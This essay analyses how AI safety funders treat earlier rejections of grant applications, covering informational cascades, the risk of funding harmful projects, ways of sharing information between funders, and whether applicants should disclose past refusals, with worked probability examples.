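Kidney transplants closely parallel grant applications, because patients on a waiting list decide in turn whether to accept a particular kidney. Juanjuan Zhang (2010), in *The Sound of Silence*, found strong evidence that American patients took earlier refusals as a sign of poor quality and became more likely to refuse too. As a result, kidneys went to waste. Experts with money at stake also copy each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of this research, describes field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own information.

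The only evidence from AI safety is anecdotal. In a reply to Linch, Dawn Drescher said she had heard of funders who reasoned that if a project suited the LTFF and the LTFF hadn't funded it, something was probably wrong with it. She named no funders or projects, and she had an interest in the problem because she co-founded AI Safety Impact Markets, a platform meant to make funding more open. The reasoning she describes is how an informational cascade starts, and it misleads funders if the LTFF never saw the application or had no money left. One of Linch's reasons for not publishing explanations of the LTFF's rejections was that they could set off such cascades.

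*Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) tested how reviewers react to an earlier rejection in machine learning, the field that much technical AI safety research belongs to. In the experiment, 133 master's students, junior PhD students and recent graduates each reviewed one of 19 unpublished papers. Some reviewers, chosen at random, were told before reading that a similar conference had rejected the paper. They gave scores 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the others did (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Reviewers also marked originality, quality, clarity and significance separately, and the difference was largest for quality.

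Stelmakh and colleagues call this a bias. But a real rejection is some evidence against a paper, so a reviewer has a reason to mark it down a little, and the experiment can't show whether 0.78 points is too much. The rejection is wrongly counted twice if a reviewer marks the paper down for it and a senior colleague who also knows about it does the same. All the reviewers in the experiment were beginners, and experienced grantmakers may react differently.

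In a separate experiment, which Stelmakh and colleagues also describe, faculty at American medical schools scored grant applications and then saw random scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. Nearly half changed their own scores, and all but one of those who did moved towards the fake ones. Because grant panels usually try to reach agreement, some reviewers may have been trying to fit in with the group without changing their minds about the application.

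Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that when a patient gets a second opinion, it may be best not to tell the second doctor what the first one thought. A funder could similarly score a project before finding out who has refused it. This wouldn't prevent a cascade if the funder then gave the refusals enough weight to override its score, but the funder would still have an independent assessment on record, which other funders could use.

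### Are many rejected projects harmful?

So far we have assumed that a refused project is either strong or a waste of money. In 2023 several grantmakers and applicants argued on Facebook about whether many refused projects would do harm. Akash (2023) collected their comments in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)*.

Kat Woods of Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety projects, started the discussion by announcing a network in which more than 50 funders could look at the same application. She often met people who felt crushed after one rejection, and she wanted them to keep trying. She argued that evaluation is noisy and that even the best funders make mistakes or see the world differently from an applicant. In her view, applicants should expect many refusals and need only a few funders to say yes.

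Claire Zabel, then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, agreed that evaluation is noisy but warned that a harmful project will also find a funder if enough funders consider it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. In her experience, "a substantial fraction" of rejected longtermist applications seemed likely to do harm, though very far from all. She didn't say what the fraction was or give examples.

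Woods replied that large funders can also overlook dangers, and that a wider group might notice them and correct false alarms. The donors in her network were going to give their money away anyway, so she thought better options might lead them to fund fewer harmful projects. She also doubted that anyone in such an uncertain field could be sure enough of a project's harm to stop others from considering it. She guessed that if 100 well-informed people looked at a disputed project, fewer than half would usually think it harmful.

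That last argument doesn't fully answer Zabel. If 40 out of 100 funders thought a project harmful, the other 60 could still be wrong, and any one of them could pay for it. But a sensible majority vote wouldn't block a project with that much support either.

Two other participants, identified in the transcript only as Larissa and Kerry, objected to how people had used the harm argument. Larissa had come to see it as a way to give a small group control over decisions, and she wasn't convinced that the group's record was good enough. She said the people in the effective altruism movement she had heard it from most had since done the movement the most damage. Kerry said people had used the argument to concentrate funding in Open Philanthropy and its allies. He noted that Open Philanthropy had supported OpenAI, whose work he considered dangerous. He preferred to tell donors about the risks and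 let them decide.

These are reasons to distrust some of the people who warn about harm, but neither critic showed that the warnings were false. The reasons do affect how much weight a new funder should give to earlier refusals. If one organisation has influenced most of them, the funder should count them as closer to one opinion than to several.

Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, asked for examples of good AI safety projects that had failed to get money in the past year. He believed that existing funders already supported enough projects that many of the remaining ones seemed to them either harmful or not very promising. Woods replied that the most common cases were projects that had received only part of the money they needed. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated grants for EA Funds, gave a reply that is harder to reconcile with Parikh's view. He said the bar had risen over the past year and now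 excluded some grants that funders would have made before and that he was confident were worth making. Neither Woods nor Larsen named a project.

A later commenter on the transcript explained why even an accurate warning like Zabel's may not help much with a particular application. A grantmaker can stop reading as soon as a project is clearly below the funding bar, often before deciding whether it would do harm. After a quick look at many applications, estimating confidently that something like 25% would be harmful is much easier than identifying which ones. A new funder that knows only that the first funder said no therefore can't tell whether the first funder saw a danger or just thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

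Woods's advice to keep applying is much easier to defend against Zabel's concern after one refusal than after nine. Suppose a quarter of the 88 projects that the first funder refuses in the running example are harmful, and later funders accept harmful projects as often as other weak ones. The second funder then supports 4.8 strong projects and 1.1 harmful ones. If we ignore the money wasted on merely weak projects, its grants are worthwhile unless the damage from a harmful project is more than about four times the benefit of a strong one. The tenth funder supports 0.08 strong projects and 0.7 harmful ones, so its grants do more harm than good even if the damage from a harmful project is only an eighth of the benefit of a strong one.

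### How much can a bad grant cost?

Austin Chen of Manifund, commenting on Linch's post, compared AI safety grants to seed investments, the first outside money a new company receives. A university wants a high average among its students, so it has good reason to avoid bad choices. A seed investor mainly wants to avoid missing the next Facebook, and can accept 99 failures if the hundredth investment returns a thousand times its cost. Chen thought grants for the long-run future were more like seed investments, although their results are much harder to measure.

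Jeff Kaufman replied that investors can lose only the money they put in, while a grant can do much more damage than it costs. For example, a funder might pay for public outreach by someone combative and unconvincing, or support a person who handles dangerous information badly.

Chen accepted that such losses were possible but thought their importance depended on how large and common they were. He described two imaginary sets of 100 projects.

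| | Big successes | Harmful projects | Close to zero | Total if all are funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First set | 1 worth +1,000 | 4 worth −100 each | 95 | +600 |
| Second set | 2 worth +1,000 each | 3 worth −1,000 each | 95 | −1,000 |

Chen argued that funding everything in the first set would do much better than trying to pick the ten best. That is true if funders are bad at picking. If a funder chose ten projects and avoided all four harmful ones, it would need to include the big success more than 60% of the time to beat the total of 600. Chen agreed that careful screening matters for the second set. Catching one of the three harmful projects would bring the total up to zero, and catching two would bring it to +1,000, if the screening didn't also remove a big success.

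The comparison either leaves out the cost of the grants or already counts it in each project's value. If each grant costs 5 on the same scale, funding all 100 projects in the first set gains only 100 after costs. A funder that made ten grants and avoided the harmful projects would then do better if it had more than a 15% chance of including the success. Even when the risk of harm is low, funding nearly everything makes sense only if grants cost very little compared with the value of a success.

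Chen's intuition was that the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and that the best often don't look promising at first. He cited his own company, Manifold, which had looked "pretty sketchy" when it applied for money. One success can show that good projects sometimes look bad, but not how often bad ones cause serious damage, and nobody in the exchange had data on that.

Kaufman's examples suggest that the weight a funder gives an earlier rejection should depend on how much harm the project could do. If a researcher wants $5,000 to try an idea on a small open model, the worst likely result is losing the money and a few months, so a funder that likes the idea can reasonably pay without investigating the rejection. If someone wants to run a public campaign or work with dangerous biological information, it is worth finding out why the last funder said no.

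## What do AI safety funders tell each other about applicants?

A funder can ask the last funder why it rejected an applicant, but in 2023 most funders did so only occasionally. Caleb Parikh, commenting on Linch's post, said that the LTFF and one team at Open Philanthropy had compared notes "semi-systematically" for about a year. Manifund had made about 20 grants by then, and Austin Chen recalled checking two of them with the LTFF or with Lightspeed Grants, another fund. He hadn't checked more mostly because he didn't want to bother people.

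Scott Alexander, who runs ACX Grants, asked why grantmakers didn't have a private chat channel to ask each other about applicants. Linch replied that they were working on something like it. He thought it could include the LTFF and its sister fund for community-building, Open Philanthropy, Lightspeed, Manifund and perhaps a few European groups. It would still leave out universities, government agencies and rich individuals, so it would have done little for donors like those who expected the LTFF to approve projects it had already refused.

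Funders also rarely referred applications to each other. Bergal and colleagues report that the LTFF paid for 327 grants over 16 months and referred two more to other funders. Those two totaled $501,000, while the average grant it paid was about $37,000, so it seems to have used referrals for unusually large requests.

### What it costs to ask

Chen thought that checking with other funders was worthwhile for grants above about $50,000 but took too much time for smaller ones. The time needed depends on how a fund takes applications. A fund that works in rounds can send out one list of 40 possible grantees and ask whether anyone has serious concerns, while one that decides on applications as they arrive has to interrupt someone with a new question each time.

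Suppose five funders each consider 40 projects a year and ask the other four about every one. Each funder receives eight lists if they all work in two rounds a year, or 160 separate questions if they all decide on one project at a time.

A check also takes as long as the slowest reply. If a funder asks five others and each has an 80% chance of answering within two days, all five will do so about a third of the time. Chen suggested a fixed deadline, such as approving the grant after 48 hours whether or not everyone has answered. Silence is then hard to interpret, because the one person with a concern may have been ill or on holiday.

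His $50,000 threshold makes sense if a funder can lose only the grant. If a check takes $500 worth of people's time and one check in a hundred turns up a good reason not to fund the project, checking saves money only on grants above $50,000. If one in twenty does, the threshold falls to $10,000. But grant size is a poor guide to how much checking a project needs if the project could do damage, and a $5,000 grant may deserve more questions than a $100,000 one.

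Learning why another funder refused a project can considerably change a funder's estimate of it. In the running example, a funder that likes a project and knows only that another funder read and refused it should put the chance that the project is strong at 56%. If it asks why and learns that the other funder actually ran out of money before reading the proposal, the chance goes back up to 67%. If the other funder had paid for earlier work and was disappointed, the chance drops to 18%, using the rates given earlier for refusals based on results.

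### Why funders keep quiet

Linch gave several reasons why the LTFF didn't publish its explanations for rejections. Some explanations rest on private information that the LTFF can't pass on to other funders. Writing them up takes time, and criticising a small project in public can look like bullying and make people angry. Applying would also become riskier if a rejection could hurt the applicant later, which could put off promising people.

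Most of these reasons also apply to private conversations. Parikh said that data protection and the sensitivity of the information made it hard to share most applications with other funders, even privately. A commenter in *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* said that a grantmaker gains nothing by criticising an applicant, and the applicant may hate them for it. Another added that a grantmaker would have to keep investigating a project after rejecting it to be sure enough to warn others, which takes time away from projects that might get a grant.

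Putting off good applicants is the harm that funders are least likely to notice, because those people never apply. Suppose that in the running example, with ten funders, a system of warnings prevented half of the 32 grants to weak projects but scared away a tenth of the strong applicants. If a weak project wastes $40,000 and a strong one produces $400,000 more than it costs, the warnings would save about $640,000 and lose about $800,000.

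Information also goes unshared for the simpler reason that, according to Linch, other funders often don't think to ask whether the LTFF has already rejected a project, and applicants don't always mention it.

### What should one funder tell another?

In the comments, Linch set out what he thought a funder should and shouldn't say about an applicant in private.

| Keep back | Pass on |
| --- | --- |
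| The proposal fell below the funder's bar | Whether the funder has paid this applicant before, unless it promised anonymity |
| Earlier results were poor, if they are public and the other funder can judge them | The funder's opinion of earlier results that only it has seen |
| Anything the applicant said in confidence, such as a family tragedy that stopped a project | Information about the applicant's character, if its source agrees; otherwise only the funder's own conclusion |
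| | An expert's opinion on whether the work is new or good, if the other funder doesn't know the field |

The general idea is to pass on what the other funder couldn't easily find out. A commenter called Tiresias would also have withheld the experts' opinions, so that each funder had to find its own expert and might hear a different view. Linch doubted that other funders always had the time or skill to do this, and said he wouldn't be very surprised to learn he had missed such information about one of his own past grants.

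His list leaves out the most common news, that a funder read the proposal and didn't think it was good enough. This makes it harder for funders to copy each other, but it also means a fourth funder won't hear about three ordinary refusals. In the running example, that funder will be about twice as confident as it should be in a project it likes.

The rule about character has a different weakness: funders can pass on a conclusion without the evidence for it. Suppose 5% of applicants have done something that should rule them out, and one funder hears a rumour about an applicant that is three times as likely to circulate if the person is guilty as if they are innocent. The chance of guilt rises to 14%. The funder tells two others, and all three warn a fourth. If the fourth treats these warnings as independent, it will put the chance at 59%, even though they all come from one rumour. Funders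 who pass on a concern should therefore say where it came from, or at least whether they looked into it themselves.

Another commenter, Yellow, objected to the whole practice. Yellow argued that if information is too private or too unkind to publish, it is odd to spread it among the people who control the money. The applicant may not know that anyone has said anything and so can't reply.

Yellow thought most of Linch's nine examples called for either a public statement or none. Funders should denounce plagiarism and faked data openly. A funder whose large grant produced nothing should say so in its own public reports, to be honest about its record. Someone who fails once with a small grant should be free to try again elsewhere, as in any other profession, though repeated failures might justify a private word. When an expert thinks someone's work is unoriginal or lacks rigour, other funders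 should form their own opinion. Yellow readily accepted that a donor who gives because "the LTFF would probably fund it" should check privately with the LTFF.

Linch disagreed with Yellow about the academic who had described a common line of research as new. Yellow saw a dispute over the quality of the work, but Linch thought the applicant had misled the fund. He thought funders should need a much stronger reason to share a low opinion of someone's competence than to share doubts about their character. But the same fact can raise doubts about either competence or character, and the applicant may have an innocent explanation, such as not knowing the older work.

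Yellow is right that private warnings leave mistakes uncorrected. If Linch had immediately shared his worries about one applicant, which he later decided were unfounded, other funders might have rejected the applicant without learning that he had changed his mind. But if funders had to publish their concerns or say nothing, they would withhold most warnings that are serious but unproven, including some about people who want to work with dangerous information. A fairer rule would be to discuss a concern with the applicant before telling anyone else, unless this would expose its source.

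### One application, many funders

Funders can also share the application itself. The Nonlinear Network, Kat Woods's network of more than 50 funders, did this in 2023. She planned to add channels where the funders could discuss applicants. She said it was hard at the time to know what other funders thought of an application, and she hoped open discussion would make it easier to spot projects that many of them considered harmful.

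One reader of *Discussion about AI Safety funding (FB transcript)* doubted that people would speak frankly to so many others. The most useful criticism is often personal, such as that the idea is good but the applicant is untrustworthy, and in a large enough group somebody may tell the applicant. If each person who sees a comment has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that the applicant hears about it is about 5% when five people see it and about 40% when 50 do. Another reader replied that it might not be bad for applicants to find out, and that comments could be anonymous.

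Other funders get permission to share through their application forms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, which SFF has since replaced, required every applicant to agree that SFF could show the full application to other funders who might be interested. Applicants could choose whether to let evaluators reveal that they had applied, their scores and the evaluators' comments about them. SFF warned on the form that some evaluators might favor applicants who allowed more openness, though others would be sympathetic to those who didn't.

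Outside AI safety, the Global Health Funding Circle (2025) may share applications with other funders in its networks unless the applicant ticks a box to refuse. It also tells applicants that it can't give them feedback.

Both forms make it easier to share a proposal than an opinion of it. A second funder may therefore see the applicant's best case without learning what the first funder found wrong with it. This helps strong applicants whom the first funder misjudged, and it lets the second funder judge independently. But it also gives weak projects another chance with no extra effort from the applicant, so funders lose whatever benefit they got from weak applicants giving up.

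According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers of the closing LTFF might pass promising applications to the new Transformative AI Fund, including some they had decided not to fund themselves. In those cases, the LTFF reapplies for the applicant. The LTFF asked for permission to share applications and promised to tell applicants where theirs had gone. The managers did not promise to include their reasons for rejecting an application, but the manager who wrote the announcement planned to advise the new fund and could presumably explain them if asked.

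A project that gets a referral like this is more likely to be strong than one that is simply refused, because the LTFF refers only projects it thinks are promising. If it referred half of the strong projects it refused and a tenth of the weak ones, 44% of the referred projects in the running example would be strong, compared with 14% of all refused projects.

### What people can see on the new platforms

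Lightcone Commons has gone further than any of these. It imported the LTFF's open applications and current ones from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Under the rules in its *Apply for funding*, every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can see an application by default. They can also show it to outside referees and say publicly that someone applied. Applicants can leave out very sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them for it. The same organisation was less flexible when it ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023. Applicants could mark information as confidential, but this kept it only from the public, not from participating evaluators or funders.

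Evaluators choose who can read their assessments of each project, but everyone else on the platform can see their rankings by default. Evaluators have a reason to share their assessments, since funders are more likely to follow someone whose reasoning they can read. Before promising any money, a new funder can look at all the applications and almost all the assessments, and can simulate how other funders would spend their money. According to *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), people can join only if the organisers trust them to keep confidences.

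Lightcone pays evaluators 2% of the money that funders allocate through them, whichever projects receive it, which may make evaluators more willing to criticise. An evaluator who decides against a project loses no income, because the money moves to the next project in their ranking, and a record of careful criticism may attract more funders. But nobody can veto a project, only argue against it, so one that nine funders think dangerous can still get money from a tenth.

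Funders can learn little from an evaluator's silence about a project on this platform. Mowshowitz says SFF's evaluators had more than 200 applications to consider in 2026 and were expected to work about 30 hours, which leaves about nine minutes per application, less any time spent in meetings. Lightcone lets evaluators ignore applications outside their field, and he planned to do so. If a project is missing from his ranking, he may have disliked it or never opened it.

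By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants and published a report on what it funded. The platform has no public list of refusals, but if an evaluator mentions that a project applied and it isn't among the published grants, readers can guess that it was refused. In later rounds, evaluators will also be able to read earlier comments on an applicant if the commenters made them widely visible. Applicants can edit their proposals at any time, so an old comment may describe a plan that has since changed.

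Much more is public on grantmaking.ai. Brooks promised that the first round's applications, reviews and decisions would be open to everyone, although applicants could keep certain sensitive details private, according to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Anyone can therefore find out whether a project was among the 548 that this round didn't fund, and often what the reviewers thought of it. The site relies on applicants to report refusals by other funders. They can add the status of their other applications and how many months of money they have left to their profiles, as private information.

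When a reader asked about the harms of such a database, Brooks acknowledged that public criticism could hurt people and projects. His team hadn't decided how to handle negative comments, but one idea was to show them only to funders whose identity the site had checked. This would protect applicants from embarrassment but recreate the private warnings that Yellow objected to, unless applicants could see the comments too. Brooks also worried that poor-quality reviews could steer money to harmful projects and that applicants would compete for popularity.

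| System | Who can see an application | Who can see opinions of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonlinear Network, as planned in 2023 | More than 50 funders | Funders in its discussion channels |
| SFF's older form | SFF's evaluators and any funder SFF chooses | The public, if the applicant agrees |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | Staff, evaluators and funders | Evaluators and funders, who could publish them |
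| Lightcone Commons, 2026 | Everyone who funds or evaluates there, and referees they choose | Whoever the evaluator chooses |
| grantmaking.ai, 2026 | Mostly public | Public |

### What lenders learned from sharing records

Lenders have much more experience of sharing information about applicants. A credit register collects information from many lenders about who has borrowed and who has repaid. Pagano and Jappelli's *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (1993) explains what happens when banks share such records. In their model, each bank knows its local customers but can't tell a safe newcomer from a risky one. Shared records let it judge newcomers as well as it judges everyone else, so fewer loans go bad. Total lending can rise or fall, because banks lend more to safe borrowers and less to risky ones. A bank may still refuse to share because it fears that rivals will use its records to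 take its best customers.

*Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (2002), a later paper by the two economists, compared countries and found that banks lent more and credit risk was lower where lenders shared information. Countries with shared records may have better banks or courts for other reasons, but the results don't suggest that sharing shuts borrowers out overall.

Sharing bad opinions can have a different effect. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini's *Public Information and Coordination* (2011) studied a change to Argentina's register that forced lenders to share their negative assessments of firms. Lenders cut back their loans to these firms even when they learned nothing new, because they expected other lenders to react. More firms then ran into financial trouble. Similarly, if one of a project's several funders posts a poor assessment, another that still likes the project may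 leave because it expects the rest to go and doesn't want to pay for work that won't be finished.

The closest equivalent to a credit record in AI safety would be a list of past grants and what each one produced. Like a repayment record, it would describe what the recipient did, unlike a rejection, which reflects a funder's judgment. Funders could share the list without revealing anyone's opinion. It would help most at renewal, when a new funder may not know how the earlier work went. It would do little for first-time applicants, who have no record, and it couldn't settle arguments about whether a piece of research was any good.

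### Three ways to share a warning

Readers of the Facebook discussion proposed three systems that would require less of individual grantmakers than an open channel does. All three were meant to catch harmful projects, but funders could also use two of them to catch weak ones.

The first is a query service, in which a trusted third party would keep a list of every project that the participating funders had rejected. A funder considering a project could ask about it, and the third party would put that funder in touch with any that had rejected it. The proposal's author preferred this to a shared database because a database would also show every rejected idea to funders who didn't care about the risks.

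Those same funders are the least likely to ask. Suppose a harmful project can apply to nine ordinary funders, each with a 5% chance of accepting it, and one reckless funder with a 30% chance. Without the service, the project has a 56% chance of being funded by at least one of them. If the nine ordinary funders always ask and always heed the warning, that drops to 30%, because the reckless funder is still as likely to accept it. That is a big improvement, but the other nine can't lower the figure further by taking more care.

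In the second system, each funder who reads an application would anonymously rate the project as probably beneficial or probably harmful, or decline to say. Everyone could see the current balance, and the network would remove the project once it seemed likely that most funders would call it harmful. Rating takes little time, and anonymity protects funders from angry applicants. However, a single funder who likes a harmful project may fund it before enough others have voted. If 80% of funders would call a project harmful, the other 20% would fund it, and the network removes it after three harmful votes in a row, it has a 49% chance of being funded before it is removed.

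The third system avoids this by having a panel of three randomly chosen funders read each application before the network sees it. If all three thought the project harmful, the network wouldn't circulate the application. If they split two to one in either direction, the application could go to a second panel. The table shows how often each version would block a project, assuming the second panel decides by majority.

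| Funders who think the project harmful | Blocked if one panel must be unanimous | Blocked if a second panel settles splits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1% | 6% |
| 40% | 6% | 32% |
| 60% | 22% | 68% |
| 80% | 51% | 94% |

A single panel that must be unanimous to block a project misses half of the projects that four in five funders consider harmful. The second panel catches nearly all of them and rarely blocks a project that only one in five funders objects to.

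The person who proposed the panel assumed that a unanimous verdict would usually match the view of a much larger group. That depends on how common harmful projects are. If a project is as likely to worry 90% of funders as 10% of them, the majority of all funders would disagree with a unanimous panel only 6% of the time. But if the average project worries just a quarter of funders, and opinions follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 3, the majority would disagree about a third of the time. Many of these errors would be rejections of projects that 51 or even 60 out of 100 funders would support, which the proposer considered fairly minor.

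A panel also takes the most work of the three, because at least three people have to check every application for possible harm, including the many that couldn't hurt anyone. Funders could use panels only for projects that involve dangerous information, public campaigns or lobbying, and use a query service for the rest, such as a $3,000 grant for computing time.

### Scoring a project before seeing other opinions

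Each of these systems can spread one funder's mistake to the others. A running balance of ratings is the riskiest, because the first two or three ratings could sway every later funder and start an informational cascade. A query service carries the same risk if a funder asks before forming its own opinion. Panels are less risky if the three members vote before they talk to each other.

Requiring reviewers to agree helps much less when they copy each other. Suppose three reviewers read the 100 applications in the running example, and a project gets money if at least two of them approve it. If they judge independently, they fund seven strong projects and fewer than one weak one, so 92% of the grantees are strong. Now suppose the second and third reviewers can see the first one's verdict, and each copies it half the time. They then fund 7.8 strong projects and 3.1 weak ones, and the strong share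 falls to 71%. With a single reviewer it would be 67%, so copying removes most of the benefit of having three.

A commenter raised this problem with grantmaking.ai before its first round and suggested collecting reviewers' opinions privately, then recording how they changed after discussion. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from other reviewers, decided against it for that round, and might do it in future. Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to finish their own rankings before looking at other people's. A screening team also reads and tags each application before the evaluators see it, so its impression may affect all of them.

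Either platform could change this fairly easily. Evaluators in the S-process already enter their own values for each application (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), so the software could hide other people's values and comments on a project until an evaluator had entered theirs. A query service could likewise answer a funder only after the funder had recorded a score and said whether it would make the grant. The funder would get the warning later, but still before any money had gone out.

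Seeing the other opinions afterwards is just as important, because funders who pool their assessments can avoid most of the weak projects that they would support separately. Pooling only works that well if the assessments were independent. Waiting to see the other opinions also takes more work, because funders have to read applications that they might have dismissed on hearing of a refusal.

A funder could still revise its score after reading what the others thought. If the platform kept both scores, it would build a record of how often funders change their minds, whose opinions they follow, and whether their first or second scores were better.

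## Should applicants disclose earlier rejections?

A funder that wants to know about earlier rejections can also ask every applicant on its form, without interrupting anyone at another organisation. But some applicants will hide their rejections, and the honest ones may lose grants to them.

### What forms ask

An application form can ask about funding the applicant has already received, applications awaiting a decision, and applications that were rejected. Funders need to know about the first two to avoid paying for the same work twice. The reasons to ask about rejections are less obvious, and several funders don't ask.

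On its older application form, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required applicants to list other money they were seeking, preferably with a guess at their chances, and any source that had provided more than a quarter of their funding in the past year. Under the heading "Unsuccessful fundraising attempts", it asked which funders had declined to support the same or similar activities, and invited applicants to guess why. It also included an optional question about funders who had supported the organisation's earlier work but had since stopped or cut back.

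The Meta charity funding circle, a group of donors whose interests include catastrophic risks, asks much less. In a single yes-or-no question, it asks whether applicants have received money from EA Funds or Open Philanthropy, or plan to apply to them for an overlapping period. An applicant rejected by both can truthfully answer no if they don't plan to reapply.

*Lightcone Commons* lists four required sections, on the work, the use of the money, the people involved and logistics. Rose and Bergal announced a Coefficient Giving programme to train and recruit people for work on AI risk. They say its form asks about the applicant, the project or organisation, and the activities that need money. Neither description mentions earlier rejections. Proposals on Manifund are public, so other funders can often see that a project failed to raise its minimum.

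A funder doesn't need to ask about its own past decisions if it keeps good records. EA Funds says the team behind the Transformative AI Fund sees thousands of applications and tracks their outcomes. Some institutions ask anyway. Dartmouth's *Senior Faculty Grant Application* (2025) has separate questions about whether a professor has applied for the grant before and whether they have received it. A professor who answers yes to the first and no to the second has probably disclosed a rejection. Dartmouth also asks for a list of applications to other funders, and anyone who isn't planning any must explain why.

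### What applicants volunteer

Applicants have little to lose by mentioning an application that is still pending. A guest manager at the EA Infrastructure Fund, the LTFF's sister fund, advised people to apply to several funders at once and tell each one about the others. In one case, that fund and Open Philanthropy both approved an applicant, then agreed on who would pay for what. The advice doesn't address whether applicants should also report the outcomes of their other applications.

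In a 2023 discussion of grantmaking, one participant proposed a standard question asking applicants whether other funders had rejected the project or a similar one, and which funders. The evaluator could then contact those funders if it seemed worthwhile. The participant accepted that this relied on honesty, but thought applicants in such a high-trust community would be willing to answer honestly.

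Another participant thought forms already did this, because one asked whether applicants had applied to or received money from Open Philanthropy. They also thought applicants generally disclosed rejections, since hiding one in a small community gains them little and could do them a lot of harm. A third liked the idea of a standard question but saw that someone would have to decide which rejections counted. A rejection from the US National Science Foundation is little evidence of whether a project suits the LTFF, while one from Lightspeed Grants might be relevant.

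Donors sometimes ask applicants in public about other funders' responses. A reader asked PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, what SFF and other funders had said when it was raising money. The reader was weighing adverse selection against the risk of relying too heavily on a few grantmakers. PauseAI US replied that it had passed SFF's Speculation Grant stage and was waiting for feedback, which it would share where it could.

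Other readers suggested that a refusal might reflect a funder's conflict of interest. Some major funders have invested in AI companies, they pointed out, and might not want to pay for work that slows those companies down. One mentioned Jaan Tallinn's investments in DeepMind and Anthropic. Another said Tallinn has other people choose his grants because of this conflict, though those people might also favour the industry more than they realise. Nobody could have raised or disputed this if the applicant had disclosed the refusal only in a private answer on a form.

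Some organisations disclose rejections only once doing so can no longer hurt them. *Arkose is closing* announces the end of a nonprofit that introduced experienced machine learning professionals to AI safety. It had held calls with 311 of them, and 78% said the first call had sped up their involvement. According to the announcement, Arkose had applied to all the major funders over the past year and was closing for lack of money. One reader regretted that outsiders couldn't learn more about the funders' reasons.

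The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research, is more open about its rejections than most applicants. Its *Unsuccessful applications* names ACX Grants and Emergent Ventures among the funders that rejected it. It also lists two inquiries that led nowhere, one of which never got a reply. A standard question about earlier rejections would need to specify whether an unanswered inquiry counts as one.

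### When silence gives an applicant away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why people may voluntarily reveal even unflattering information. Their argument applies when a person can keep quiet but can't lie, and everyone knows that the person has something to reveal.

Suppose equal numbers of applicants have had zero, one, two and three refusals, and each can prove how many. In the running example, their chances of having a strong project are 20%, 14%, 9% and 6%. If nobody disclosed their refusals, a funder would put everyone's chance at the average, 12%. Applicants with no refusals would therefore disclose that. The average among the rest would fall to just under 10%, so applicants with one refusal would do better by disclosing it. Those with two would then do the same, and the funder could assume that anyone still silent had three.

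Grant applicants may never start disclosing their records voluntarily. Those with no rejections should be the first to do so, but they can't easily prove that nobody has turned them down. Funders also don't know who has applied elsewhere.

Ronald Dye modelled a similar problem in 1985, with company managers who may or may not have news about their firm. Investors can't tell a manager with nothing to report from one who is hiding bad news, so managers can safely keep bad news to themselves. Similarly, a rejected applicant can look like someone who has never applied.

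In the earlier mix of applicants, half are new and half have been refused three times. A funder that can't tell them apart would estimate every applicant's chance of being strong at 13%. If applicants disclosed their rejections, it would estimate 20% for the new ones and 6% for the others.

The effect of disclosure on grants depends on the funder's bar. Without disclosure, a funder that likes a project raises its estimate that the project is strong from 13% to 54%. A funder that requires 50% would then fund the previously rejected projects it likes, although only 34% of them are strong. A funder that requires 60% would turn down even the new projects it likes, 67% of which are strong.

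However, disclosure often wouldn't change a funder's decision. If a strong project gains $400,000 and a weak one loses $40,000, as before, a funder should support any project with at least a 9% chance of being strong. On those figures, it should still fund a project it likes after six independent refusals, but not after seven. Funders who hope for a few large successes therefore benefit less from asking about earlier rejections than funders who want most of their grants to succeed.

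### What happens when some applicants lie

Asking applicants directly about earlier rejections makes it harder for them to stay silent, because they would have to lie to hide one. The table shows the funder's estimate for each kind of applicant before reading the proposal, assuming the funder knows how many applicants lie but not which ones.

| Rule and behaviour | New applicant | Three refusals, admitted | Three refusals, hidden |
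| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No question, nobody tells | 13% | | 13% |
| Question, everyone honest | 20% | 6% | |
| Question, half of those with refusals lie | 15% | 6% | 15% |

When funders ask about earlier rejections and half of the rejected applicants lie, the honest ones are much worse off than if funders hadn't asked. Most of what they lose goes to new applicants and liars. Each lie also makes the question less useful to funders, because a "no" becomes weaker evidence that an applicant hasn't been rejected before.

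A selfish applicant would decide whether to lie about an earlier rejection based on the chance of being caught. Suppose admitting the rejection would lower their chance of a $40,000 grant from 40% to 30%. Lying is then worth $4,000 on average. If being caught would cost them $80,000 in future grants, they would lie whenever the chance of discovery was below 5%. The participant who trusted a small community to keep people honest may be right about applicants who expect to stay in the field. Someone who wants only one grant has less to lose, and many lies would go unnoticed because funders seldom share information about applicants.

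Vague questions also put careful applicants at a disadvantage. One applicant might list every unanswered email, as The Unjournal did, while another lists only formal rejections. The first looks worse, although both have had the same experience. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave some applicants to a $40 million programme a "revise and resubmit" response and kept the form open for three more months so they could resubmit. An applicant who never did could reasonably say that Coefficient had not rejected them.

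### What funders gain and applicants lose

Disclosure helps funders mainly because they learn whom to ask. Without it, a funder that asks four others about each of 40 projects sends 160 questions. Suppose instead that applicants list their refusals, and half of the 40 projects have had three each. The funder will like only one or two projects from that half, so asking every funder that refused them takes about four questions. It can also avoid repeating expensive checks, such as finding a specialist to judge whether the work is new, if the previous funder will share what it learned.

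Disclosure can also help an applicant who was rejected for reasons unrelated to quality. If they can show an email in which the funder says it ran out of money, a later funder won't mistake the decision for an ordinary rejection.

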